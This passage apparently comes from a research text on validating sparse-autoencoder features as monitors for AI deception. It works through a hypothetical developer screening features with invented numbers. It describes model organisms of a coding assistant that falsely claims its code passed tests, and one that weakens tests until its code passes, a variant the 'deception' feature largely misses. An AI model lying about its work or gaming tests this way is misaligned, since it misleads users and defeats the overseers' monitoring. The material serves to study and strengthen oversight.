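Developers still have a practical reason to prefer a stable feature, because held-out data cover only the kinds of text they collected. A feature that recognises lies by a turn of phrase could pass a test on those data and then fail when the model words its lies differently. Many unstable features in GPT-2 respond to word fragments, so stable features may be less prone to this failure, but the seed studies didn't test whether they work better on new kinds of text. Testing the feature on reworded and translated replies would address the problem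 more directly, without any retraining.

Stability also matters for maintenance. If the developer trains a new dictionary after updating the model, an unstable feature will probably be gone, and the developer will have to search for a monitor again. But a strict stability rule might exclude the only feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

Stability is therefore useful for a monitor but not required. However, low error rates can't support the claim that the model itself uses the feature as a unit. Even if the noon feature in the time-of-day example detected noon without mistakes, this wouldn't show that its dictionary describes the model better than the one without a noon feature.

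If a feature doesn't reappear, a researcher can still make a narrower causal claim, either about the effect of changing that one direction or about a small subspace that does reappear.

### The order of checks in a worked case

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, so that the more laborious ones only have to cover a few features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer wants to know when a coding assistant deceives users about its work. The developer has a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of the model, and one of them is labeled "deception".

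The developer first writes down the claims and the pass marks:

| Claim | Pass marks |
|---|---|
| Detection | Fires on at least 50% of deceptive replies, at most 0.5% of ordinary honest replies and at most 10% of near misses |
| Silence | Misses at most 20% of deceptive replies, both on held-out data and in every model organism |
| Mechanism | Has a match in all ten new dictionaries, and ablating it lowers the share of lies by at least 20 points and by five times as much as ablating similar features |

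Setting the marks first prevents the developer from adjusting them to fit the results. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud similarly wants researchers to register their predictions before generating any test data.

The developer also writes down the assumptions behind the mechanism claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose this as a general rule after finding that none of the ten papers they audited had a section on such assumptions. They also want researchers to test at least one assumption and explain what follows if it fails. Here, the developer assumes that setting a feature to zero doesn't put the model in an unusual state, and plans to check this by also setting the feature to its average value.

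The next step is to check which of the 16,384 features fire on 200 deceptive and 200 honest replies. About 1,900 features fire on at least half of the deceptive replies, but 1,840 of these also fire on more than a tenth of the honest ones, because they respond to things like punctuation or Python code. The remaining sixty include "deception" and a feature labelled "reports of finished work", which a search for suspicious labels would have missed.

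The developer then predicts which of the 60 features will reappear after retraining, using Lim and colleagues' classifier, already fitted on a related model. It classifies 41 as stable, including "deception". The developer keeps the other 19, since many predictions of instability are wrong. But if nearly all 60 had been classified as unstable, the developer might sensibly have dropped the mechanism claim and skipped the retraining.

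The developer trains ten new dictionaries, which takes 120 GPU-hours if each needs the 12 hours that Chanin reported for a small model. These ten runs test all 60 features at once. Thirty-three features have a match in all ten, so each has a reappearance probability of at least 0.74 with 95% confidence. If all 60 had a probability of only 0.7, about two would have matched in all ten by chance. The feature "Reports of finished work" matches in only three runs, so the developer can't use it for the mechanism claim, but it can still become a monitor.

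A developer who only wants a monitor can skip both stability steps. For a large model, retraining should come after the next step because it may cost more than writing test replies.

That step is a test on 400 new deceptive replies, 3,000 ordinary honest ones and 400 near misses, with thresholds set on separate data. It eliminates 55 of the 60 features. Of these, 38 also fire when the model honestly reports a failed test, and 12 fire on stories about lying or quoted lies. The other five rarely fire on the new deceptive replies, so they had passed the first screen because of some peculiarity of its examples. "Deception" does well:

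| Replies | "Deception" fires on | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 356 of 400 | 89% |
| Ordinary honest | 6 of 3,000 | 0.2% |
| Near misses | 28 of 400 | 7% |

With 95% confidence, it misses at most about 14% of deceptive replies like these. "Reports of finished work" catches 84% and also passes.

Three of the five remaining features are still candidates for the mechanism claim, so the developer ablates each of them on prompts that often lead the model to lie. Only "deception" passes. Setting it to zero lowers the share of lies by 35 points, from 60% to 25%, while ablating features with similar activation lowers it by an average of 4 points. Setting "deception" to its average value has almost the same effect as setting it to zero. Ablating a feature for contradicting earlier results lowers the share by only 6 points. Setting a feature for expressing certainty to zero lowers it by 30 points,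 but setting that feature to its average lowers it by only 3, so most of the 30-point drop probably came from putting the model in an unusual state.

Next, the developer trains a linear probe on the same examples. At the same false-alarm rate on ordinary replies, the probe catches 376 of the 400 deceptive replies, more than any of the features does. But "deception" catches 10 of the 24 replies that the probe misses, so the two together miss only 14. "Reports of finished work" catches 7 of those 24. The other three features catch at most one each, so the developer drops them.

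### A late failure

"Deception" has passed every test so far. For the last test, a separate team trains two model organisms without revealing what is wrong with them. The developer may not change the features or the thresholds.

The first organism claims that its code passed tests that it failed. "Deception" fires on 180 of its 200 deceptive replies. The second weakens the tests until its code passes, then truthfully reports that the code passed. This misleads users just as much, but "deception" fires on only 22 of 200 such replies and "reports of finished work" on 64, so the silence claim fails for both features.

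The table shows how many features were still in the running for each claim after each step.

| After this step | Detection | Silence | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16,384 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Firing screen | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ten new dictionaries | 60 | 60 | 33 |
| Held-out replies and near misses | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ablation | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison with a probe | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blind test on model organisms | 2 | 0 | 1 |

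The developer can still claim that "deception" detects at least 86% of outright lies about test results, if the lies resemble those it was tested on. The developer can also claim that the feature contributes to such lies, though describing the whole circuit would take further tests. The developer can report only error rates for "reports of finished work" and shouldn't say that the model uses it as a unit.

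The safety case also has to describe the failure precisely. In an example from Barez and colleagues, researchers should say that they found no deception circuit among the tenth of nodes and edges with the highest scores, rather than that no such circuit exists. Here, the safety case could say that the feature's inactivity is evidence against false statements about test results, but not against other ways of misleading the user.

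Even the detection claim doesn't justify acting on every alarm. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive and the rest are ordinary honest replies, only about 31% of the feature's alarms will be correct. A person or a second detector should therefore review the alarms, as Bal's first rule requires.

Finally, the developer records the versions of the model and the dictionary, the layer, the thresholds, the test replies, the results and the software build. The build can change the results. When Bal ran the same training and tests on Windows instead of Linux, the degraded SAE gained one more match, and the matched feature never fired. That feature was so close to the cut-offs that rounding differences changed the result.

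The record should also list the events that require new tests, such as fine-tuning, quantizing or pruning the model, training a new dictionary, allowing longer conversations, adding new kinds of tasks, and using the feature to train or select models. A feature can also stop working for reasons nobody anticipated, and Barez and colleagues warn that such failures can be silent. The developer should repeat the tests at regular intervals as well, and whenever the number of alarms drops suddenly.
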